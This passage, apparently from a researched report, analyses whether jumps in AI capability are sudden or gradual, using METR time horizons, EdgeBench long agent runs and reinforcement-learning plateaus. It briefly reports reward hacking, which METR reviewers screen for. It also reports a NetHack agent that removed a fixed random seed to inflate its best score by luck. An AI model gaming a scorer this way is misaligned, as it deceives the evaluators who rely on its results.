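In the 20-token example, prediction would be fairly easy. Suppose each new model halves the error rate per token, from 20% to 10% to 5% over the first three models. A forecaster could expect the next two to reach 2.5% and 1.25%, and so to get 60% and 78% of whole answers right. This works because the forecaster knows both the trend and how errors per token translate into correct answers.

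Often at least one of these is missing. On their six task sets, Wei and colleagues saw the loss improve before the scores did, but they couldn't use it to predict the model size at which the scores would jump. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the major design changes they had suggested.

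The objection is therefore valid against many claims that a jump was predictable, but not against the claim that gradual progress underlay it. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* was published as recently as 2024. A fair test of predictability is to choose the measure and the formula before seeing the larger model's results.

### Gradual progress during training

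A sharp rise with model size may also look gradual over a single model's training. Xia and colleagues tested OPT models of six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, using copies saved during training. Each copy answered questions from 74 multiple-choice task sets in BIG-bench, with two worked examples before each question. The researchers then compared 12 task sets on which the finished models' scores rose steadily with size and 6 on which the scores jumped.

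On those 6, accuracy rose gradually during training, although it fluctuated a lot from one saved copy to the next. The researchers kept the usual all-or-nothing grading, so a gentler metric can't explain the gradual rise. It was visible because they had observed many more stages between a weak model and a strong one.

They also found that models of different sizes had similar accuracy when they had similar perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Average accuracy on the 6 task sets began to climb steeply when perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1. A small model may finish training before its perplexity falls that low, while a large one continues past that level. Researchers who compare only finished models therefore see accuracy before and after the climb, but little of the climb itself.

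Still, each score was an average over many questions, so these results can't show whether pass rates on single questions also rose gradually. Baherwani and colleagues' experiments with single predictions suggest they may not have.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested a different explanation: some models may fail because they have had little practice with a type of question, even if they know much of what it asks about. They call such practice "training on the test task". It means training on data that prepares a model for that kind of test, without showing it the test's own questions and answers.

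The researchers compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same training compute, models released after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data relevant to each benchmark, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. After this training, the gaps shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks.

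They tracked the jump on MMLU as the older models went through this extra training. They fitted a curve that stays at the guessing level up to some amount of compute and then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute and calculated R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains.

| Practice questions | Training compute at which scores start to rise (operations) | R² of the straight line |
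|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

After 64,000 questions, scores began to rise at about one twenty-third of the original compute, roughly the compute of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters instead of 6.9 billion. Accuracy was still the metric, but the jump had become a fairly steady rise. Results on GSM8K were similar.

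The question format seems to have caused much of the problem on MMLU. Normally, the model sees four labelled options and has to pick one. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, scores rose more smoothly and the newer models lost their advantage. They also rewrote two other tests in the labelled format, and a large gap between older and newer models appeared where there had been almost none.

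This fits the earlier example of many tasks that share one requirement. If that requirement was the format, the jump is a real change in what the model can do under test conditions, but not a sudden gain in knowledge of law, history and medicine.

The extra training may also have taught new skills, especially for GSM8K, where it included about 600,000 mathematics examples, so small models may not have been able to solve those problems beforehand. But the experiment does show that the size at which a jump occurs depends heavily on training data, which weakens any claim that an ability needs a particular size. Wei and colleagues saw a sign of this in 2022, when PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing on 14 task sets where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not.

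### Evidence for a sharp change in the model

A pass rate can therefore rise sharply even when the underlying change is gradual. The gradual change may be in accuracy on each token, in knowledge that a model can't yet use in the required format, or across model sizes that nobody tested. Even if one of these contributed to the rise, a sudden change may also have contributed.

Zhao's monograph recommends checking whether a jump survives a change of metric, a different selection of questions and a different prompt, and examining the mechanism inside the model. GPT-3's improvement in arithmetic looks much smoother under a different metric. The jump on MMLU remains under the Brier score but mostly fades with a different question format or more practice. Neither jump is good evidence for a sudden change in the underlying knowledge or skill.

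The copying skill in the Pythia models is a better candidate for a jump in the model itself. Baherwani and colleagues produced most of the skill in an earlier checkpoint by changing only the attention patterns. The scoring stayed the same, so it can't explain the difference, but the patterns may have formed gradually between that checkpoint and the later one.

To show that a sharp change comes with model size, researchers would need several training runs at each of many closely spaced sizes, all with the same task-relevant training data. They would need to see the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones stay flat and then rise between neighbouring sizes, with a specific internal mechanism appearing at the same point. Removing that mechanism should remove the ability, and adding it to a slightly smaller model should produce it. Training that many large models would be very expensive,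 which is why Zhao and colleagues used small models and partly reset existing ones.

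## Agents on software tasks: solved always, never or sometimes

Most of the jumps described so far were on tasks with answers a few words or digits long. The evaluation organisation METR gives AI agents longer tasks, such as writing a function, training a classifier or solving a cybersecurity problem, and runs each task several times. When an agent solves half of the tasks of a certain length, the repeated runs show whether it solves the same half every time. METR is better known for the time horizon, a figure it calculates from the averages.

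### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long skilled people take, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

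METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as quickly as possible. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are usually about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get a valid time this way, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

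METR tests a model by connecting it to a scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and returns their results. The agent attempts each task in six independent runs, with limits on time and tokens. A program scores each run as a success or failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the job.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

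ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α is higher for better models, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e^(−β). The 50% horizon is the t that makes the right-hand side zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. This is the same curve the first section used for single tasks, with 1/β replacing s and log₂(t) replacing the threshold.

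Because of the last substitution, this formula gives the same predicted pass rate for two tasks that take humans the same time, even if one is trivial for the model and the other is beyond it.

### Tasks that take people about two hours

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. METR found that among the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

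All six of GPT-5's runs had the same result on about 67% of the tasks. That would have happened on only 3% of the tasks if GPT-5 had had an even chance on every one, and on 29% if its pass rates had been spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The 50% score therefore lies between always solving half the tasks and solving every task half the time, though it is nearer to the first.

Six runs can miss an occasional failure. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass all six runs 53% of the time. Some of the tasks that were never solved may also have been faulty. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and updated 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing or the scoring contained errors.

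The fitted curve is gradual mainly because the time a task takes humans only imperfectly predicts how difficult it is for a model. Some two-hour tasks have thresholds far below GPT-5's ability and others have thresholds far above it, and the curve averages over both.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a four-in-five chance of success. At the 50% horizon, t₅₀, the left-hand side of the formula is ln 1, which is zero. At the 80% horizon, t₈₀, it is ln(0.8/0.2), or ln 4. Subtracting one equation from the other removes α:

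β·(log₂(t₅₀) − log₂(t₈₀)) = ln 4

log₂(t₅₀/t₈₀) = ln 4 / β

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon therefore depends only on the slope, β. The ratio is one half when β = 1.39 and one quarter when β = 0.69.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives both of METR's original horizons for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives them for Claude Opus 4.5. The other rows of this table follow from those figures and the formula.

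| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 137 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Ratio | 5.5 | 10.7 |
| β | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 90% horizon implied by the curve | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% horizon implied by the curve | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |

The Decoder may have read too much into the slope when it concluded that Opus 4.5 was mainly better at longer tasks. It based this on the model's 80% horizon, which was about the same as that of older models. But the two fitted curves cross at about 20 minutes, so the newer and generally stronger model would be worse on anything shorter. In a research note, METR tried giving every AI the same slope, β, and Nguyen and Fithian confirm that this predicts held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the ratio between the horizons is the same for every AI, so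 much of the difference between 5.5 and 10.7 would be noise.

The seven seconds in the last row of the table are an unreliable estimate, made by extending a curve far beyond the region where the data determine its shape. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### What the slope means for one task

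GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes could come from succeeding every time on four out of five 25-minute tasks and never on the fifth, rather than from failing a fifth of the time on each. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every day may therefore find it much more reliable than the horizon suggests, or useless. The 80% figure is a better guide for someone who gives it many new and varied jobs, provided they resemble METR's tasks.

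A flat slope is also consistent with single tasks having no sharp thresholds. The same curve would appear if every two-hour task had a 50% pass rate and every 25-minute task an 80% one. Repeated runs rule this out for GPT-5 and show that retrying helps it less than such uniform pass rates would imply. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it solved about two thirds at least once in six runs, whereas a 50% chance on each task would have given 98%.

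Dividing the average of p(1 − p) by the slope of the aggregate score, as in the section on averaging, gives a rough transition width for GPT-5's single tasks. If k of six runs succeed, k(6 − k)/30 is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p). It is zero when all six runs have the same result and between 0.17 and 0.30 otherwise. Since about a third of the tasks had mixed results, the average over all tasks must be between 0.06 and 0.10. The slope of the fitted curve at the 50% point is β/4, or 0.14 per doubling of task length.

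Dividing gives an s of 0.4 to 0.7 doublings, so a typical task goes from a 10% to a 90% pass rate while the model's horizon grows by a factor of three to nine. On the fitted curve, the same rise requires the horizon to grow by a factor of 220. The curve is more gradual because tasks of equal length have different thresholds. By the variance formula, the standard deviation of those thresholds is about three doublings, so a two-hour task can easily be as hard for the model as a typical 15-minute or 16-hour task.

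This estimate makes the strong assumptions that all the tasks share one s, that doubling a model's horizon has the same effect as halving a task's length, and that the slope for the whole set of tasks also applies to this small group. Still, it suggests that single tasks switch far more sharply than the fitted curve, but not in one step.

Whether the switch looks like a jump then depends on which models someone compares. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for OpenAI's o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. Each horizon is at most about double the previous one, so a typical task should have shown intermediate pass rates along the way. The last horizon is more than five times the first, so comparing only those two models would show many tasks going from almost never solved to almost always solved.

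### A difficulty for each task

GPT-5's results come from one model and one range of task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, the latest from May 2026, and found that, across the whole set, repeated runs agree more often than the usual curve predicts. If every task of a given length had the same pass rate and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been unanimous, meaning all passes or all failures. That figure is so high because many tasks are much too easy or much too hard for a given AI. The actual figure was 83%, so mixed results were less than half as common as expected.

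Their main statistical model uses item response theory, a group of methods that estimate the ability of those tested and the difficulty of the tasks from the same results. Each task has its own difficulty θ, and the chance of success for an AI with ability α follows from

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂(t)) + family effect + task effect

The function f converts human time into average difficulty for AIs. METR's tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks. The family effect accounts for a whole family being harder or easier than f predicts from human time, and the task effect does the same for a single task.

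An AI may do better or worse on a particular task than its ability and the task's difficulty predict, perhaps because it has seen similar code. Nguyen and Fithian therefore let the actual pass rate vary around the predicted one. This makes repeated runs correlated, so a success in the first run raises the expected chance of success in the second. A seventh run of the same AI on the same task then adds less information than a run on a new task.

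This correlation also limits how well a single threshold can describe each task. If an AI's pass rate depends partly on how well the task suits it, a stronger model can have a lower pass rate than a weaker one, as happened with some programs when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra looked for security flaws. The threefold to ninefold range above does not account for this.

### A stretch where longer is not harder

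METR's usual formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted difficulty as a flexible curve that can only rise with human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take people half an hour were little harder for the AIs than tasks that take a few minutes.

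Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look equally large on METR's chart. The average threshold for 4-minute tasks is close to the average for 15-minute tasks on the scale of ability. A model that improves a little therefore gets better at both at about the same time, and its horizon jumps across that range. The jump comes from expressing ability in minutes rather than from a large change in the model.

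To test their curves, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. Both of their new statistical models beat the shared-slope version of METR's formula on all 12 measures. For most individual AIs, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and a large part of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch changes the estimated horizons of earlier AIs more than those of recent ones.

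Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their ability estimates (α) without converting them into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how able the AIs were on these tasks, even where the number of minutes is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, since their fit doesn't use release dates.

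### Longer tasks and the results of November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. However, it had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The next month, METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated in a progress report.

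There are so few hard tasks that a handful of results can change the estimate a lot. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results on them. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

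If the slopes in the table above still held, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours (using GPT-5's slope) or 2.5 hours (using Claude Opus 4.5's). With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, the pass rate on a typical task would rise from 10% to 90% in roughly 6 to 11 months, while the average pass rate over all tasks of the same length would take more than two years to rise that much. Six to 11 months is slow for a jump, but agents could still go from usually failing a task at the start of a year to routinely completing it by the end.

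Nguyen and Fithian point out that new, longer tasks might not continue the straight part of their curve. If the curve had another flat stretch beyond a day, the horizon would rise sharply without much gain in ability. If it had a steep one, the horizon would appear to stall.

The November update also covered work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on such hard-to-score tasks too, but the 27-hour figure does not apply to these tasks.

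### Doubts about the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own circle. If those people were unusually fast, every task would look shorter than it is for a typical professional, and the horizons would be too low. The horizons could just as easily be too high. METR thinks its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, because the people it timed had to start from scratch, like new employees or freelancers.

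*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors could matter. METR's formula treats each human time as exact and leaves out failed attempts. Including the uncertainty in the times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

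The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because multiplying all the human times by the same number shifts every horizon equally on a logarithmic scale and doesn't change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. If METR gave its harder tasks to its better people, the long tasks would look too short and the measured trend would be too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

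The choice of tasks matters at least as much. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimates shifted even for models that had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. GPT-4's large shift may also be partly due to the flat stretch, where a small change in estimated ability makes a big difference in minutes.

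### Is a doubling always worth the same?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI has units of equal worth, whereas each degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat. Scores can rank models, but they can't show whether one improvement was larger than another. Any success at making a scientific breakthrough would be transformative, and a higher success rate only a bonus, while in other jobs the last few percentage points matter most.

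The flat stretch shows that Lewis is right about time horizons, at least between 2 and 30 minutes. Estimated ability has the same problem, because its units also depend on the tasks. So does the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks but doesn't express the result in human time. Time horizons do have the advantage that employers can understand what "twice as long" means, even if a task that takes twice as long isn't always twice as hard or twice as valuable.

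A 50% success rate is of little use where nobody checks the results. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, in its discussion of Marcus, gives one estimate that unsupervised commercial use needs 95% to 99.9%. METR has replied to similar questions that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects higher levels of reliability to follow the same trend. This is plausible but untested, and on GPT-5's curve the 95% horizon was under 4 minutes. A company would learn more from running its own tasks many times than from any of these horizons.

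### Benchmark tasks and real work

Most of METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. They have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, they don't involve other people, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin notes that no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of the tasks. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is out of date, but METR agrees with the general point. In its own follow-up work, METR found that success rates are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

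Human time also predicts AI success less well in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found a low correlation between the two for questions about videos, and another group's study that found the same for a wide range of jobs. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' estimated success rates on real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are far below what a horizon of 27 hours would suggest.

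METR's formula can turn these figures into rough horizons. If tasks in the two ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours on average, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes for the March figures and about 2.2 hours for the October figures. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but it is less than a tenth as long. Part of the difference in length may come from how OpenAI estimated the hours, since a researcher who knows the code needs less time than the newcomers METR hired.

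Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that agents' performance on real work is falling further behind the extrapolations, especially at 80% success. The same rough curves partly support this. Their slope flattens from 0.69 in March to 0.46 in October, so the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, while the 50% horizon more than doubles. But these 80% horizons are extrapolated from two points, both for tasks longer than two hours, and an error of a few percentage points in the success rates would change them a lot. The tasks may also have changed, because researchers who trust their agents more are likely to give them harder work.

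Success depended as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models to users.

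## Long agent runs and reinforcement learning

METR tests finished models, so each model is a single point on the curve. Researchers can get a more detailed record by following one system as it improves, such as an agent working on the same problem for hours or a model being trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

### Twelve hours on each of 134 tasks

*EdgeBench*, from ByteDance's research group Seed, collects 134 long tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, machine-checked proofs and games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours per task. Five models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1) worked on every task in three separate 12-hour runs.

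During a run, an agent could repeatedly submit its work to a grading program and get feedback, such as a score or a list of failed tests. The model's parameters didn't change, so the agent could learn only from the earlier attempts and feedback kept in its files and context. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit, so the score on one task can rise in several steps.

Some tasks improved steadily, some stayed flat for a long time and then leapt, and some went backwards. But the average over all 134 tasks was smooth. The researchers fitted it with a log-sigmoid curve:

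S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time since the run began, S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time at which the curve reaches half of S_max, and β is the curve's steepness. This is the same logistic curve as in earlier sections, except that the logarithm of time replaces ability and the ceiling can be below 100.

The fit had an R² of at least 0.997 for each of the five models. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. In longer tests of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks, R² was at least 0.993. The error fell steadily as the researchers averaged over more tasks, from one to all 134.

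The scores for Claude Opus 4.8 show how gradually the average rises. The model scored 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. The log-sigmoid curve through those three scores has a ceiling of about 54 points, a midpoint of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1.06. The curve gives 51.3 points at 12 hours, which matches the model's actual score. On this curve, the average reaches 10% of its ceiling after about 6 minutes and 90% after about 6.5 hours.

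### One uneven record

In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave, using data from the LIGO detectors. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Only 27 of the submissions raised that score by at least 0.1 points.

The overall score was a weighted average of five parts. Between the fourth and fifth hours, the agent concentrated on calibrating the masses of the two objects that had produced the wave. Its score for their speed and separation jumped from 64.2 to 89.0. This part had a weight of 30%, so the jump added 7.4 points, which accounts for the entire rise in the overall score from 52.3 to 59.7. Later, the agent corrected the timing and remaining errors of the Hanford signal, raising its score for that part from about 47 to 95. This part had a weight of 15%, so the increase added about 7.2 points.

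So even the score on this one task was an average that made its largest jumps look smaller. A jump of 7.4 points on one task raises an average over 134 tasks by only 0.06 points.

### ByteDance's derivation

The ByteDance researchers also tried to explain why the average has this shape. They treat each task as a network of small pieces of credit, each locked or unlocked. Unlocked pieces help the agent unlock others, just as getting a program to run makes it easier to find the remaining bugs.

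Let x be the unlocked share of the score that the agent can eventually reach. If every unlocked piece is about equally likely to help with every locked one, the number of useful connections is proportional to x(1 − x). The expected rate of progress is then

dx/du = βx(1 − x)

where u measures how far into the task's difficulty the agent has searched. Progress is slow at the beginning because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because there is little left to unlock.

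To connect u with time, the researchers assume that each additional level of difficulty multiplies the search required by the same factor. If that factor is ten, an agent that gets through one level in an hour needs about ten hours for the next and a hundred for the one after. So u grows with the logarithm of time, and the solution for a single task is a log-sigmoid curve.

A task with only a few large pieces of credit will still improve in jumps, at partly random times. Averaging over many tasks removes this randomness. But the average is a single log-sigmoid curve only if the tasks have similar values of β and their midpoints lie close together. This follows from an identity:

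average of x(1 − x) = X(1 − X) − variance of x across tasks

where X is the average of x. Suppose half the tasks are complete and the other half haven't started. X is then 0.5, where the formula for a single task gives the fastest progress, but none of these tasks is improving at all.

### Close midpoints or spread thresholds?

In ByteDance's derivation, tasks improve at about the same time, and the average is smooth because expected progress on each task is gradual. This is almost the opposite of the spread-threshold explanation, in which the average is smooth because tasks improve at different times.

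The fitted curve is consistent with each of these explanations. If every task's score jumped from zero to its final value in one step, and the logarithms of the jump times followed a logistic distribution, the average score would follow a log-sigmoid curve exactly. To match the curve for Opus 4.8, 80% of the jumps would have to come between about 6 minutes and 6.5 hours, which seems quite possible for such varied tasks.

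The ByteDance researchers acknowledge that widely spread midpoints could also give a smooth S-shaped average, in which case t_mid and β would describe the mix of tasks rather than how the agent learns. They assume the midpoints are close together because their derivation requires it. The variety of the single-task records makes this assumption doubtful but doesn't refute it, since jumps at random times could produce some of that variety.

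Comparing the three runs of each task would help show whether the timing of jumps is mostly random or depends on a threshold specific to each task. If it is mostly random, the jumps in two runs of the same task should be about as far apart in time as the jumps in runs of two different tasks. If each task has its own threshold, runs of the same task should jump at similar times.

### What the close fit is worth

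Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well as the log-sigmoid, so its R² of 0.997 doesn't strongly support that curve over the others. On the 100-point scale, the typical error was 0.390 points for the log-sigmoid and 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404 for three rivals. Even a straight line against the logarithm of time was off by only 0.717 points.

The closest alternative is the log-probit curve, with an error of 0.398. This curve would result if task difficulties followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The ByteDance researchers prefer the log-sigmoid because an agent's attempts build on each other, but they call this "a mechanistic preference, not an empirical exclusion".

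They also fitted the best score so far, which can't fall. If an agent breaks something that used to work, the curve stays flat, so the average looks steadier than the agent's actual work. The best score can also rise through luck. During the benchmark's development, an agent playing the game NetHack removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, but its mean was 484. The researchers revised or excluded tasks with this kind of problem.

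To check whether agents did more than get lucky, the researchers compared Opus 4.8's results on 17 tasks when it worked continuously for 12 hours and when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best result. It averaged 43.0 points with continuous work and 36.1 with restarts. This supports the idea that earlier progress helps later progress, but it isn't evidence that the midpoints lie close together.

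### Why reinforcement learning can stall at zero

In reinforcement learning, the model typically makes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then changes the model's parameters so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.

Common methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same is true if every attempt succeeds. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability that all G attempts have the same result, when each has a chance p of success:

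p^G + (1 − p)^G

With 16 attempts per problem, this gives:

| Pass rate on the problem | Chance that the model learns nothing from it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.003% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the average reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The model could not do the task at all, so the training had nothing to reinforce. According to *POPE* (2026), training longer or using more problems per step doesn't help when the model almost never succeeds.

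Once some attempts succeed, training makes similar attempts more likely. More problems then have both successes and failures, so the model has more to learn from. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) measured how much the pass rate on a problem rose by the next time it came up in training. Problems that the model had solved one to six times out of eight gained 16 to 18 percentage points. Those at the two extremes gained only 5 and 2 points.

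These gains are roughly proportional to p(1 − p), the same expression as in ByteDance's derivation, though here progress is measured in training steps. If the pass rate followed this rule exactly, going from 0.1% to 10% would take slightly longer than going from 10% to 90%. Starting from one in a million, reaching 10% would take 2.6 times as long as going from 10% to 90%, and a pass rate of exactly zero would never rise. So a long flat stretch followed by a fast rise doesn't require any sudden change in how the model learns.

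### From near zero to near 100%

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a rise on DELTA, a benchmark of programming problems grouped into families. In one family, based on the puzzle game Manufactoria, the model has to write a program for a factory that accepts only robots whose coloured tape contains a certain sequence. The researchers invented the programming language, so the model could not have seen it before.

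Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved none of these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct programs, made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, but it still wrote almost no fully correct programs.

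From there, the researchers went back to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its pass rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

The model was probably still learning during the flat stretch. Each training step normally included 768 attempts, so a pass rate of 0.5% would mean about four correct programs per step, which is too few to see on a chart of the average but enough to reinforce. The partial credit had helped by bringing the model to the point where it occasionally succeeded.

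The final score is an average over 100 test puzzles, so here the average itself jumps. The puzzles all depend on the same strategy, which explains why their thresholds would be clustered. Pass rates on single puzzles must also have risen quickly, at least when measured in training steps, because an average can't rise much more sharply than its tasks typically do.

The same model showed another jump when it learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It trained on 6,000 problems from six families. Its pass rate stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to 70%. Sun and colleagues think it had learned to write reliable code for collisions, which all six families need.

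On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the pass rate stayed at zero even with partial credit. Sun and colleagues warn that averages over mixed sets of problems can hide such cases, because progress on easier problems outweighs them.

### Easier problems as stepping stones

Adding easier problems can also produce the first successes. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small model to find a route through a star-shaped network with ten arms, each ten points long. The model never succeeded with ordinary reinforcement learning, or with three other methods that reward intermediate steps or encourage varied attempts. When half the training problems were smaller networks, with five arms of five points each, it learned to solve the large ones too.

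Other easy problems didn't work. When the extra networks had only two arms, the model often learned to try two arms and then give an answer. When the arms were only two points long, it could look up the answer without learning to search. In both cases the average reward levelled off at around 50%, because the model solved only the easy half of the problems.

The gaps in difficulty also matter. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply numbers. The model got more than 90% right within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but it got none right in 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers.

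They then trained it on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits. The model learned the lengths in order, starting to improve on each one soon after it had started to improve on the previous one. With wider gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, performance on the next length stayed flat for much longer, and performance on the longest never rose above zero.

The theory uses the same formula as strict scoring, so a model that gets each step right with probability q solves about q^L of the problems with L steps. At q = 0.9, it solves about 59% of problems with 5 steps, 21% of those with 15 and 0.9% of those with 45. Training on short problems raises q, so the model also becomes more likely to solve longer ones.

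How much the model can learn from problems of length L is roughly proportional to q^L(1 − q). If the next length is only a little longer, the model starts solving those problems while it is still learning from the shorter ones. If the next length is much longer, q has to be very close to 1 before the model solves any. By then, it makes so few mistakes on the short problems that it learns from them very slowly. The result is a long plateau, then a jump if training continues for long enough.

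A task's threshold can therefore depend on what else is in the training data. The theory covers only problems that differ in length. Huang and colleagues point out that hard problems can also need rarer skills or other kinds of reasoning, such as planning.

### Smooth curves for average reward

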